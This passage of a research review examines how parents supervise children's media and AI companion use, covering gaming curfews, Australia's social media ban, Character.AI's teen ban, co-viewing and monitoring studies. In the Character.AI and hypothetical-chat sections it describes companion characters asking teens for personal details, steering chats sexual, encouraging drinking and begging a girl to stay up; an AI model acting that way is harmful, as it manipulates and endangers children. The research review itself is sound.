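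*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared heavy play before and after the 2019 rule, using records from Unity, whose software many games run on. The records cover over 7 billion hours of play and 2.4 billion player profiles in the 11 weeks before and after. Play counted as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week. The share of profiles playing heavily in a given week rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% after it. Several countries with no such rule, including Belgium and Sweden, had larger increases over the same weeks, so the rise is probably ordinary fluctuation. The 2021 rule did not reduce heavy play either.

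Seven billion hours sounds like enough to settle the matter. The trouble is that the records have no ages in them, and the rule applied only to minors. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in September 2020. Suppose they made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and that the law worked perfectly, so that not one minor played heavily again. The total would have dropped from 0.77% to 0.72%. The actual movement, with or without a law, was more than twice that, in the other direction. The researchers had also decided beforehand that they would count only a doubling of the odds as meaningful. If the same standard applies to a fall, then heavy play would have had to halve, and a rule that touches 6% of the players can't do that. (Tencent's figure dates from after the 2019 rule, so the share may have been higher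 before. It would have had to be about half for the law to pass the test.)

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that the missing ages are a key limitation. They still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, which is more than the data can support. Unity's records also come chiefly from small companies' games. If Tencent enforced the time limit and a small studio didn't, some children may have moved to the small studio's games, and the data would then have included the games they moved to but not the ones they left.

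Surveying children directly solves the problem of knowing their ages. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of just under 11. The children's reported playing time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day after the 2021 rule, and 93.6% complied with it.

Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. The rule allows three hours in an ordinary week, or about 26 minutes a day, while an average of 44 minutes a day is over five hours a week. Some of the excess may be offline games, which the rule doesn't cover, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may include them. Some children may also have given the answer that the law required, since a child who plays on a parent's account has a reason not to report it. With no comparison group, it's also hard to say how much of the 16-minute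 drop the rule caused. Under-reporting would make the rule look more effective than it was, whereas the Unity data could hide a change in children's play because they also included adults.

Wang, in *Restricting Video Games in China*, avoids part of this problem by using a national household survey that records age. He compared 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the 2021 rule covered, with 18- and 19-year-olds, whom it didn't, before and after the rule took effect. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups, such as a popular new game. Minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older group. The survey still relies on self-reports and had fewer than a thousand high-school students in each round, but the finding is in the same direction as Zhou's. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* also found less gaming among rural adolescents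 after the rules.

The 2021 rule probably cut the time that Chinese minors spend on games. But Wang found no measurable improvement in their grades, how much they studied, or their health, and their self-reported well-being got slightly worse. The rural study cites evidence that children switched to short videos instead.

Wang also cites reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account to get around the login limits. Some surely did so in secret, but a parent who hands over the phone is letting the child bypass the law, so even the strictest system in the world relies on caregivers.

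South Korea had a narrower limit from 2011 to 2021, when it barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and early morning. The law was meant to protect sleep, which makes it the closest legal equivalent to a parent keeping a phone in the kitchen overnight. The evidence on it is thin. Zendle and colleagues cite one analysis of self-reported data, which suggested that the restrictions did not reduce playing time. Playing time is also not the best test of a night ban, because a teenager who moves two hours of play to before midnight gets the intended benefit without playing less.

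### Barring children altogether

Australia has limited access rather than time. Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for systematic failures. Parents can't exempt their children, and neither parents nor children face penalties.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children before the law began and again three months later, and published the first results as *Early days, early insights* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the ban still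 had them or had opened new ones, which eSafety blamed on the platforms' weak age checks. The figure in iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* is much more impressive, but it doesn't show how many children left, since a child who loses an account can open another.

A separate study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same period. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account, and 9% to 29% had used someone else's, depending on the platform. About two-thirds had run into an age check, most often a request for their age or a photo.

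The Newcastle results by age are slightly more favorable to the law than the overall result. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, but it rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. If use in the younger groups would otherwise have risen too, the law held back an increase that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. This is a guess, since the 408 adolescents were split into three age groups and the ban was only three months old. The researchers expect the full effect to take years to emerge.

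Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports from the eSafety data that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before the ban, while their parents became less aware of it. A girl who has lied about her age to keep her account has a new reason not to tell her mother if a man messages her there. Neither study shows that this has happened, but a ban that most children evade could easily make supervision harder.

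Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in AI chatbot use, though some people had expected children to move from social media to chatbots. This is only mildly reassuring, because so few children left social media that hardly any needed a replacement.

Bans may do more for children who haven't started using a platform. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research suggesting that age at first use, along with parents and schools, may matter as much for adolescents' mental health as restricting platforms. This fits the idea that rules work best early, but families who hold off until 14 differ from other families in many ways that could also explain the result.

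### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

The closest thing to an access limit on companion AI came from a company. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 29 October 2025, facing lawsuits that accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters. Until the cutoff on 25 November, minors could chat for at most two hours a day, according to *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones). Afterwards the company offered them Stories, in which users pick characters and a genre, then choose between set paths instead of typing freely. *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (YPulse) reports that safety advocates were unconvinced.

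This limited content as much as access, since a teenager could keep the app and the characters and lose only open-ended conversation, the feature in which nearly all the harm can occur. If the limit had held, the girl who was up at one in the morning could not have had that kind of conversation there.

Whether the age limit held depends on how well Character.AI could identify users under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the announcement. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes its enforcement of age limits as weak and signing up with a false age as easy. Stated minimum ages do little by themselves. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that nearly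 half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds, although the most popular ones require users to be at least 13.

Nobody appears to have counted where the under-18s went. The nearest evidence is *Caught in a Mafia Romance (2026)*, an analysis of Reddit posts by Character.AI users. It has a category for posts about moving to other platforms, and it found that users had built tools to help people migrate. The posts are not specifically from minors, and people who write about leaving an app are hardly typical of those who leave. Still, the posts show that someone who wants to continue a role-play elsewhere can find instructions.

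Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*), so the company is unlikely to publish an evaluation. The best remaining source of evidence is probably the keyboard records that Maheux and colleagues used, which would show if a child stopped typing to Character.AI in late November and started typing the same things to ChatGPT the next day. Their published data end in September 2025, two months too early. Until somebody extends them, a parent who relies on a ban like this one should assume that some children gave a false age or switched apps, and should check the assistant still on the phone.

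## Talking about it and using it together

A parent who can't rely on a ban can still talk with their child about a companion character or use the app with them. The common advice to watch television with your children covers both talking and watching together, but the two are associated with different results. A parent can watch a whole film with a child without discussing it, or discuss it the next morning without having seen it.

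Talk can succeed without reducing viewing, since its purpose, as *A matter of style* explains, is to change how violence on screen affects a child. It can also go wrong in more ways than a limit can, because a parent can say almost anything. *Parental Mediation of Media Effects* sorts comments by tone into negative, positive and neutral, and Mendoza (2007), in *Mapping Parental Mediation and Making Connections with Media Literacy*, gives "That's not real", "He sure is cool" and "What do you think will happen next?" as examples. Children whose parents say positive things about television tend to be less critical of it. A questionnaire that asks only how often parents discuss television therefore combines comments that may have opposite effects. This may partly explain why Collier and colleagues found no link between talk and their four outcomes combined.

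### What a comment can change

Nathanson and Cantor (2000), in *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons*, ran an experiment with 351 children in second to sixth grade, roughly 7 to 12 years old. They encouraged some of the children to think about how the victim in a violent cartoon felt. Boys who watched the cartoon without this prompt were more inclined to aggression afterwards than boys in a control group, but boys who got the prompt were not. Neither the cartoon nor the prompt affected the girls.

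The prompt presumably worked by directing the boys to the fact that being hit hurts, which cartoon violence tends to leave out. It didn't lecture them about cartoons being drawings. Still, the result covers only one cartoon and the time just after it. The comparisons are also with the control group, so one group of boys can differ clearly from the controls while another doesn't, even if the two groups are fairly close to each other.

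Because the daughter mostly uses the chatbot alone, it matters a lot how long the effect of an adult's comment lasts. A master's thesis by Hilton (1995), *Parental Evaluative Mediation Used to Lessen Violent Television-Induced Aggressive Behavior*, reviews older experiments in which an adult commented on an aggressive film in front of a child. Children became more aggressive when the adult approved of the violence and less aggressive when the adult disapproved, but the reduction lasted only while the adult stayed with them.

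In a 1997 survey by Nathanson, by contrast, children whose parents criticised violent television were less likely to learn aggression from it, even from programs they saw without their parents. Because it is a survey, it is weaker evidence than the experiments, which suggest that a parent's disapproval may stop having an effect once the parent leaves the room.

The kind of criticism seems to matter as well. In a 2004 experiment, Nathanson compared factual comments, which explain how a television program is made, with evaluative comments, which criticise the characters and what they do. The evaluative comments worked better. Adults often start by telling children that a chatbot is only a computer program, which is a factual comment. If the television result carries over to chatbots, such comments are less useful than evaluative ones.

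Some comments may even do harm. Mendoza describes a study by Nathanson and Renée Botta of what parents said about the bodies on television. Comments on incidental details, such as how thin an actress was, were associated with worse body image in adolescents, while comments on the story were associated with better body image. A parent who criticises an actress for being too thin still draws attention to her weight. The evidence is weak because college students and their parents were recalling conversations from the students' high-school years, but it's plausible that well-meant comments can backfire in this way.

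Experiments on talking about media violence have had mixed results. Cantor and Wilson, in *Media and Violence*, reviewed several ways of reducing aggression linked to media, including help from parents, and found that success varied widely, with marked differences by age and sex.

### Why silent company can backfire

Nathanson (1999), in *Identifying and explaining the relationship between parental mediation and children's aggression*, surveyed 394 parents and children. The children were in second to sixth grade. Children whose parents talked with them about violent television, or restricted it, had weaker aggressive tendencies, in general and in response to television. Children whose parents watched it with them had stronger aggressive tendencies in response to television. The later pooled correlation for co-viewing is in the same direction.

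Nathanson's explanation is that children learn from their parents how seriously to take violent television. In her data, children whose parents talked to them about it or restricted it tended to pay less attention to it or think it less important, and the children who did so were less aggressive. If a parent watches a violent scene with a child and says nothing, the child may conclude that the parent is fine with it.

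But the link may come from shared taste instead. Parents who enjoy violent programs watch them with their children, who see more violence and may have picked up a liking for it. Those children might be just as aggressive if they watched without their parents, in which case the parents' silence has no effect.

*Parent and child perspectives on the presence and meaning of parental television mediation* (Nathanson, 2001) offers some support for both explanations. Parents who liked violent television tended to co-view it, and parents who disliked it tended to discuss or restrict it, as the shared-taste explanation predicts. Children also took co-viewing as a sign that their parents endorsed the program, as the approval explanation predicts.

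Children also took talk as endorsement, which is a problem for the approval explanation. If children become more aggressive because they think their parents approve, talk should have been associated with more aggression, but it was associated with less. Perhaps what the parents said outweighed the impression that they liked the program. Or perhaps the impression of approval matters little, and both findings reflect which parents choose to talk and which choose to watch.

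Other evidence is just as divided. Mendoza cites a study which found that young children watched most children's programs without their parents and most adult programs with them. A high co-viewing score may therefore partly measure how many adult programs a child sees, which supports the shared-taste explanation. But Nathanson reported the link with co-viewing only for aggression in response to television. If co-viewing families were simply rougher, their children should have been more aggressive in general too. Nathanson's overview, *Parental Mediation of Media Effects*, leaves open whether children's attitudes explain the link.

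Hilton tested this in a trial with 38 preschoolers aged four and five, who all watched the same short fistfight from the film *City Heat*. Thirteen watched alone, thirteen watched with a parent told to sit silently and answer any question with "Shh! Let's watch the show," and twelve watched with a parent who then discussed it using a script. The children then played for ten minutes on camera, and trained observers counted their aggressive acts.

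| What the child did | Children | Average aggressive acts in ten minutes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched alone | 13 | 0.84 | 1.57 |
| Watched with a silent parent | 13 | 1.43 | 3.01 |
| Watched with a parent, then discussed it | 12 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Hilton's averages fall in the order that the approval explanation predicts, but chance could easily produce differences of that size. The standard deviation for the silent-parent group is twice its average, so one or two rowdy children probably account for most of its aggressive acts. The trial's design suited the question, but its sample was far too small. With a dozen children in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, which would be an enormous effect for a short talk. Hilton also concluded that the clip was too short to make anyone aggressive, in which case there was no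 effect for the talk to reduce. And because each playgroup combined one child from each condition, a child who hit could have set off the other two.

For a parent deciding what to do while watching with a child, the uncertainty matters less than it might seem. If children take a parent's silence as approval, a few critical comments solve the problem. If the cause is shared taste, the comments do no harm, but only changing what the family watches would make a difference.

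### Company and learning in small children

The case for co-use is stronger for learning, at least among small children. Taylor, Sala and colleagues (2024), in *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning*, pooled 17 experimental studies with 1,288 children aged 0 to 6. Children learned slightly more from a screen when an adult took part (Hedges g = 0.198, 95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.337, with outliers removed). With an effect of that size, the average child who had an adult's help would score higher than about 58% of children without it. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the team estimated the effect at around 0.15.

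All the outcomes measured learning, such as recognising letters, picking up new words or following a story. The studies give no evidence on whether an adult's company protects a child from upsetting content, manipulation or overuse. Most used pre-recorded video, one used a touchscreen app, and none used anything like a chatbot. In eight studies, the adult was a researcher reading from a script. Taylor and colleagues rated 16 of the 17 as having a high risk of bias, often because the researchers had designed their own tests. The benefit was larger on those tests and roughly zero on standardised ones, though that difference disappeared once the team removed the outliers.

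Co-use in these studies usually includes talk. In some comparison groups the child watched alone, and in others an adult sat with the child without interacting. The result is therefore mostly evidence that an adult who points, asks and explains helps a child more than an adult who is absent or silent.

A child who learns more when an adult takes part might also learn more from bad content. *Parental Mediation of Media Effects* suggests that a parent's presence during television viewing can make children feel good and help them learn, but may also make them more accepting of stereotypes or violence when the program is harmful. Similarly, a father who cheerfully plays along with a sexist or possessive companion character could make his child more accepting of that behavior.

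### Eleven families on Character.AI

Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI Companions Together*, asked American mothers and their teenagers, aged 13 to 15, to explore the companion app Character.AI together over four weeks between August 2025 and January 2026. Five of the 16 families dropped out for lack of time, which suggests that this kind of supervision may take a lot of work.

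The families began with an hour-long briefing on risks and safety. In the first week, each mother and teenager talked together to at least three characters from categories the researchers had set: an assistant, a fictional character and a role-playing character. In the second week they chose their own characters, and each wrote a short story about a teenager discovering the site. They sorted what they had seen into green, yellow and red flags. The teenagers used the site alone only after this, with a check-in of about five minutes on each day they used it. They also built a character of their own. At the end, the researchers interviewed each family for about an hour.

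Several mothers found that their children had better judgment than they'd expected. When a character asked 14-year-old Harper for her Instagram handle, she made one up. (All the names are pseudonyms.) Other mothers found gaps in their children's judgment. Noah, also 14, took a while to notice that a character called Death was turning the conversation sexual, and his mother was both pleased and unsettled that he hadn't expected it. Ella thought a character was joking when it encouraged her to drink heavily, until her mother pointed out what it had said. Maya and her mother had agreed that she would leave if a character was rude, but she stayed because she found the rude ones fun.

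A mother reading Ella's chat log afterwards could have spotted the line about drinking, but she couldn't have learned from the log that Ella took it as a joke, which is more useful to know.

The teenagers learned mostly about the software. They noticed that different characters described themselves blushing and fidgeting in nearly the same words. Avery, a fan of the singer Brandi Carlile, noticed that the Carlile character made up a stepson. Ella found that a pirate character's talk of rum triggered a content warning, but an "ex-best friend" character's threats of violence did not. Several teenagers decided that the characters were more fun to use with other people than alone.

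The families also planned for awkward moments. Some felt rude leaving mid-conversation, so they settled on a short exit line such as "gotta go, bye!" They planned to leave a character if its questions felt too personal, and to avoid relying on "support" characters when they felt vulnerable, because the reassurance had seemed hollow.

The study by Gupta and colleagues doesn't show whether any of this protected the teenagers, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure harms such as lost sleep, personal details given away or attachment to a character. The sample also makes the results look better than they would elsewhere. Most of the families were well-off and well-educated, most described trusting relationships, and only one of the 11 teenagers reported having used a companion app before. A teenager who has confided in a character at night for six months may not want to try the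 app with a parent, and may no longer find the character's repetitions funny.

The study may also have reassured some parents too much. One mother said she felt less afraid of companion AI by the end, and another said she wasn't worried about her son's solo use because she'd already had a preview of it. But the preview isn't fully reliable. Lucas, 13, said he felt free to insult the characters when alone and confirmed that his mother's presence had changed his behavior.

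Ten of these teenagers apparently first encountered companion AI in an activity that their mothers had signed up for and visibly enjoyed. If children read co-viewing as endorsement, as Nathanson's findings suggest, some of these teenagers may have concluded that companion apps are fine. That risk is smaller for a child who already uses one, and the mother has more to find out.

### Teaching children how chatbots work

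Building a character seems to have taught the teenagers more about the software than anything else in the study. Lucas was surprised by how quickly he could make one. Owen told his character to answer only "zzz", but it kept talking, which showed him that the underlying system had its own instructions. He also thought that people who understand the technology less are more likely to get attached to it. That's plausible, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test it. A school could test it by having half its classes build characters and comparing, a few months later, how much the pupils in each half tell companion apps about themselves.

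Research on television suggests keeping expectations modest. The review *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* concluded that media literacy teaching doesn't work by itself, but that help from parents probably does, as do exercises meant to change children's attitudes to violence. Cantor and Wilson were slightly more positive, finding that some longer courses changed attitudes toward media violence and that a few reduced aggressive behavior. A child who has learned how television is made may answer questions about it better and still copy the violence.

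The Character.AI study also has evidence of that gap. Some families felt rude logging off in the middle of a chat even though they knew nobody was there. Knowing that a character is software doesn't seem to stop people from responding to its manners, so a lesson on how chatbots work should probably include practice in ending a chat.

### How many parents talk about chatbots

*What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over half of American parents of 13- to 17-year-olds have ever talked with their teenager about chatbots, while about four in ten have not. A single warning about cheating on homework would count as having talked. Parents may also overstate how much they talk, because good parents are expected to.

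Around three in ten parents weren't sure whether their teenager used chatbots, which makes it hard to know what to discuss. In higher-income households, 56% of parents had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% in households earning under $30,000 a year. Lower-income parents were also more comfortable with teenagers getting emotional support from a chatbot (three in ten, compared with 18% of all parents). So lower-income parents were more accepting of this riskier use but less likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots. They may have less free time, or fewer affordable alternatives for a child who needs someone to talk to.

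### Two conversations about the same chat

Suppose the 14-year-old shows her father last night's chat. The character told her that nobody understood it the way she did. It asked which school she went to, and she answered. When she typed at midnight that she had to sleep, the character begged her for ten more minutes, and she stayed for an hour.

In the useless conversation, her father tells her that it's only a computer program, that it doesn't care about her, and that she shouldn't be up at that hour. All of this is true, and she already knew it. He doesn't ask why she stayed, so neither of them understands that any better, and she has no better way to end the chat tonight. She has also learned that showing him a chat can get her a lecture.

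In the useful conversation, he asks what it was like when the character begged, and she says she felt mean. He suggests they open the app and say goodbye three times to see what happens. The character begs every time, in almost the same words. He says he doesn't like that, because it's a trick for keeping her up, and a friend who knew she had a maths test in the morning would have told her to go to bed. They agree that next time she'll type one goodbye and close the app without waiting for an answer, and that if a character asks for her school, she'll invent one.

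This conversation is made up, and no trial has compared it with the other one, but parts of it have some support. His remark about the friend resembles Nathanson and Cantor's prompt, since it brings in somebody the scene leaves out. His open criticism of the begging is an evaluative comment, and it also makes her less likely to take his trying the app as approval. Saying goodbye three times lets her see the repetition for herself, as the teenagers on Character.AI did, and the exit line comes from the plans those families made.

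He can judge the conversation by what she does afterwards. If she logs off at eleven and doesn't tell her next character where she goes to school, the talk has reduced two of the harms, even if she chats just as much in the early evening. If she's still awake at one, he can go back to keeping the phone in the kitchen. He'll only find out if she tells him or he checks.

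## Monitoring what the person does

A father who wants to check his daughter's chats with an AI character can read the full log or a summary that gives only, for example, the hours and topics. He can do this openly, so that she knows what he sees, or covertly, by going through her phone or installing a hidden app. Nobody appears to have compared these options in a trial with chatbots. Most research on monitoring examines how parents learn what teenagers do outside the house and whether knowing it helps.

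### How parents come to know things

By the 1990s many studies had reported that adolescents whose parents monitored them were less likely to break the law. According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall's *A Historical Overview of the Field*, most of those studies measured how much parents knew about the adolescent's friends and activities, and treated that knowledge as proof of monitoring. A mother whose son told her everything would have scored high on monitoring even if she had never asked him a question.

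Stattin and Kerr (2000) separated parents' knowledge from monitoring in *Parental Monitoring*. They surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents about three ways parents might learn things: the child tells them (disclosure), they ask (solicitation), or they require the child to get permission and account for where he is going (control). As in the earlier studies, children whose parents knew more were better adjusted. But the parents' knowledge came mostly from disclosure, which was also more closely linked to good behavior than solicitation or control was. Control was linked to better adjustment only after the researchers accounted for how controlled the children felt, and feeling controlled was linked to worse adjustment.

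The protection that researchers had credited to parental monitoring may come from children telling their parents what they do. It is also possible that neither protects them, since a boy who hasn't stolen anything has less reason to hide what he did that evening.

The argument doesn't fully apply to chat logs. In 2000, parents couldn't follow their son to the park, so they depended on what he told them. A father with the log can read what his daughter said to the character without her telling him. Reading the log should work if parents protect children by knowing enough to step in. But if children are safer because they bring their troubles to a parent, reading the log gives him the facts without the protection that comes from her confiding in him.

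### The replies, and tests over time

Tilton-Weaver and Marshall had also criticised the old measures, but they think Stattin and Kerr overstated what their own scale showed. Only one of its questions asked whether adolescents wanted to tell their parents things, while others asked about keeping secrets. A girl who answers truthfully when her mother presses her may therefore score much like a girl who volunteers everything, so "voluntary disclosure" is too strong a name for what the scale measures.

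Other critics replied that parents' efforts may work through disclosure, because a parent who asks gets told more. Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009) describe a study with results of this kind, but it surveyed families only once, so it couldn't show what came first. A study by Fletcher and colleagues followed adolescents for a year, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that it measured monitoring and knowledge at the same time, so it couldn't show which of those two came first either.

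Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, ran a better test. They questioned 1,515 Swedish pupils once a year for three years, starting at about 13, and compared each family's answers with its own usual level, as Geurts and colleagues did for social media. Delinquency included shoplifting, threats and assault.

| More than usual in one year | Outcome a year later | Standardised coefficient |
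|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Delinquency | -0.18 and -0.16 |
| Rules and permission | Delinquency | -0.06 and -0.06 |
| Parents' questions | Delinquency | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Parents' questions | Disclosure | 0.17 and 0.16 |
| Delinquency | Disclosure | -0.06 and -0.10 |

Disclosure predicted less delinquency a year later, more strongly than rules did. Asking didn't predict delinquency, but it did predict disclosure, which partly supports the critics. Multiplying the coefficient from asking to disclosure by the one from disclosure to delinquency gives about -0.03 over two years, a small effect by the benchmarks that Geurts and colleagues used. Adolescents who got into trouble also told their parents less the next year, so part of the link between silence and trouble runs from trouble to silence.

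All the answers came from the adolescents, a third of whom had dropped out of the study by the third year. Hardly any were delinquent. Their average delinquency score was about 1.03 on a scale that starts at 1, so a few pupils account for most of the variation the model could explain. An earlier Dutch study of 309 adolescents, which used the same kind of model, found no effect of disclosure on later delinquency, but it may have been too small to detect one.

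Researchers disagree about whether parents protect adolescents by asking what they do. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, which covered several countries, found that adolescents whose parents asked more also told them more at the time, but not later, once the analysis controlled for earlier disclosure and other parenting. A summary of a Swedish cohort, *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, reports that asking had no protective effect and could make things worse for adventurous teenagers and those on poor terms with their parents. Yet Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite an American study in which mothers' questions predicted less delinquency among young adolescents who had a lot of unsupervised time or doubted their parents' right to know. That finding may apply to teenagers who use chatbots alone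 late at night, since they are also unsupervised.

### Prying and hiding

Adolescents tend to tell their parents less as they get older, so a 15-year-old who stops describing her day isn't necessarily in trouble. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 longitudinal studies, found that disclosure to parents gradually falls slightly (d = -0.15) and secrecy rises slightly (d = 0.19).

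Prying may speed this up. *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents and both their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. For mothers, the adolescents' increased secrecy helped explain this.

In *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues give a reason to doubt that prying makes adolescents more secretive. They surveyed 244 Dutch adolescents three times, three months apart. A conventional analysis gave the familiar result that prying predicted more secrecy (0.11). But when they compared each adolescent with his or her own usual level, prying no longer predicted secrecy. Adolescents who had been more secretive than usual reported less prying three months later (-0.39 and -0.27), perhaps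 because their parents gave up or had less to pry into. The conventional result seems to come largely from stable differences between families, since homes with more prying also tended to have more secrecy (r = .65).

That study was small and lasted six months, so it can't rule out that prying does modest damage. Both studies also measured how the adolescents felt, with Dietvorst and colleagues asking, for example, whether parents were always "nosing into my business". A father who reads his daughter's chats without her finding out may not count as invasive on such a scale. The research applies to cases where she finds out or already feels watched.

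The evidence on hiding online behavior is weaker. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Parental Mediation and Adolescent Problematic Internet Use*, surveyed 539 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 16 and asked how often they did things like minimising the browser when a parent walked in. Pupils who hid more tended to have more symptoms of problematic internet use (r = .55), a far stronger correlation than any between supervision and harm in the pooled studies of restriction and talk. Pupils who got on better with their parents tended to hid less (r = -.35) and have fewer symptoms (r = -.42). Pupils whose parents talked with them about the internet tended to get on better with them (r = .42).

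Liu and colleagues conclude that talk improves the relationship, which reduces hiding, which reduces problematic use. Their statistics fit that sequence, because talk had almost no link with problematic use after they accounted for the relationship and hiding. But they questioned everyone only once, so heavy use could just as well lead to hiding and then to quarrels. The .55 correlation between hiding and problematic use is also partly a matter of definition, since people who can't control a habit commonly conceal it. For a parent, hiding is probably more useful as a warning sign than as a cause to address directly.

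### Apps that watch the phone

Parental-control apps do some of this watching automatically, by blocking apps, showing a child's location or copying messages to a parent. In *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, Ghosh, Wisniewski and colleagues (2018) surveyed 215 American parents and their teenagers aged 13 to 17 to find out who uses these apps. Parents were more likely to use them if they gave their children little autonomy, or if their teenagers reported being victimised online or having trouble with their peers. More parental control was associated with more online risks. As with other kinds of supervision, trouble prompts parents to use the apps, so the survey can't show that the apps fail, but it gives no sign that they reduce harm either.

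Teenagers and younger children dislike the apps. In *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh, Wisniewski and others read 736 children's reviews of 37 such apps, and 76% gave a single star. The children complained that the apps restricted too much, invaded their privacy and hurt their relationships with their parents. People who write reviews are often angry, and children can dislike things that protect them. The complaint about relationships matters more, because Stattin and Kerr found that parents relied most on what their children told them, and parents lose that when a child stops confiding in them.

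A later review, *Do Parental Control Tools Fulfil Family Expectations for Child Protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2024), found benefits in some studies and no effect or new conflict in others. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall consider it an open question whether teenagers experience tracking apps as another form of invasion.

### What parents see of AI companions

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *What Parents Can See*, a study by Thomas Berkane and colleagues of posts on Reddit. The team collected posts from January 2023 to July 2026 in six parenting forums and two forums for teenagers, and kept 1,628 about young people using AI for company, emotional support, role-play or sex. Of these, 1,489 came from the teenagers' forums and only 139 from the parenting forums. The researchers checked a language model's labels against those of two people on 100 posts, then used the model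 to label the uses, risks and benefits mentioned in each post.

| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' forums | Parenting forums |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice, as a use | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual chat, as a use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

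Parents raised sexual content as a risk about seven times as often as teenagers, while teenagers described comfort and company as a benefit about five times as often as parents. Teenagers mentioned attachment more than any other risk, and some raised risks that no parent did, such as chatbots giving opinions on the ideal waist size.

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what a parent outside the conversation can notice. Some uses leave a trace beyond the chat, as when a mother catches her son on Character.AI at midnight. Parents notice these, which is why they mention dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages leave no such trace, but they are easy to spot when a parent skims the log. When a girl tells a chatbot about a fight with her best friend, there is no outside trace and nothing in the log stands out. Her mother could scroll past such messages every evening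 for months without realising that she was telling no one else.

The ways parents supervised fit this explanation. In the parenting forums, 39% of posts described restriction, 37% monitoring (labeled "supervision" in the study), 32% talk and 3% using the AI together. Monitoring mostly meant reading chat logs, and restriction typically came after a discovery. Parents named companion apps in 24% of posts, compared with 49% for teenagers. PolyBuzz was the only companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, and it came up mainly when a parent had just found it on a child's phone. One parent knew that their daughter was deleting her chats.

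The sevenfold gap is a poor measure of what parents fail to see, however. Teenagers mentioned romantic or sexual chat in 25% of their posts but treated sexual content as a risk in only 6%, so many of them know about it and aren't worried. Parents likewise mentioned emotional support in 19% of posts but called it a benefit in only 5%. How often each group mentioned these uses is a better measure, and those gaps are much smaller. Teenagers mentioned emotional support in 31% of posts, against 19% for parents, and romantic or sexual chat in 25%, against 36% for parents.

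The forum posts are also a skewed sample. Parents tend to post when something has gone wrong, so posts about a shocking log will outnumber posts about an uneventful one. Their children may be any age, and some were very young, while anyone can post in a teenagers' forum. The sample is also small. With 139 posts, the 47% could easily be between 39% and 55%, the 5% is seven posts, and restriction and monitoring differ by three posts. The language model agreed only moderately with the human coders about when a post described emotional support as a benefit. The visibility explanation is still persuasive, but testing it would require comparing each child's log with what their parent guesses it contains.

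### Whether to read the log

The best argument for reading a child's conversations is that parents often don't realize how little they know about the risks their child meets online. Kuldas, Sargioti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?*, cite two surveys in Ireland that asked children whether they had met someone face to face whom they first got to know online. Among the parents of children who had, 37 of 40 were unaware in one survey and 65 of 92 in the other. In their own survey of 388 Irish parents, confident parents mostly reported that their child had met no risks. Kuldas and colleagues infer from a statistical model that those parents probably underestimated the risks, but they didn't ask the children.

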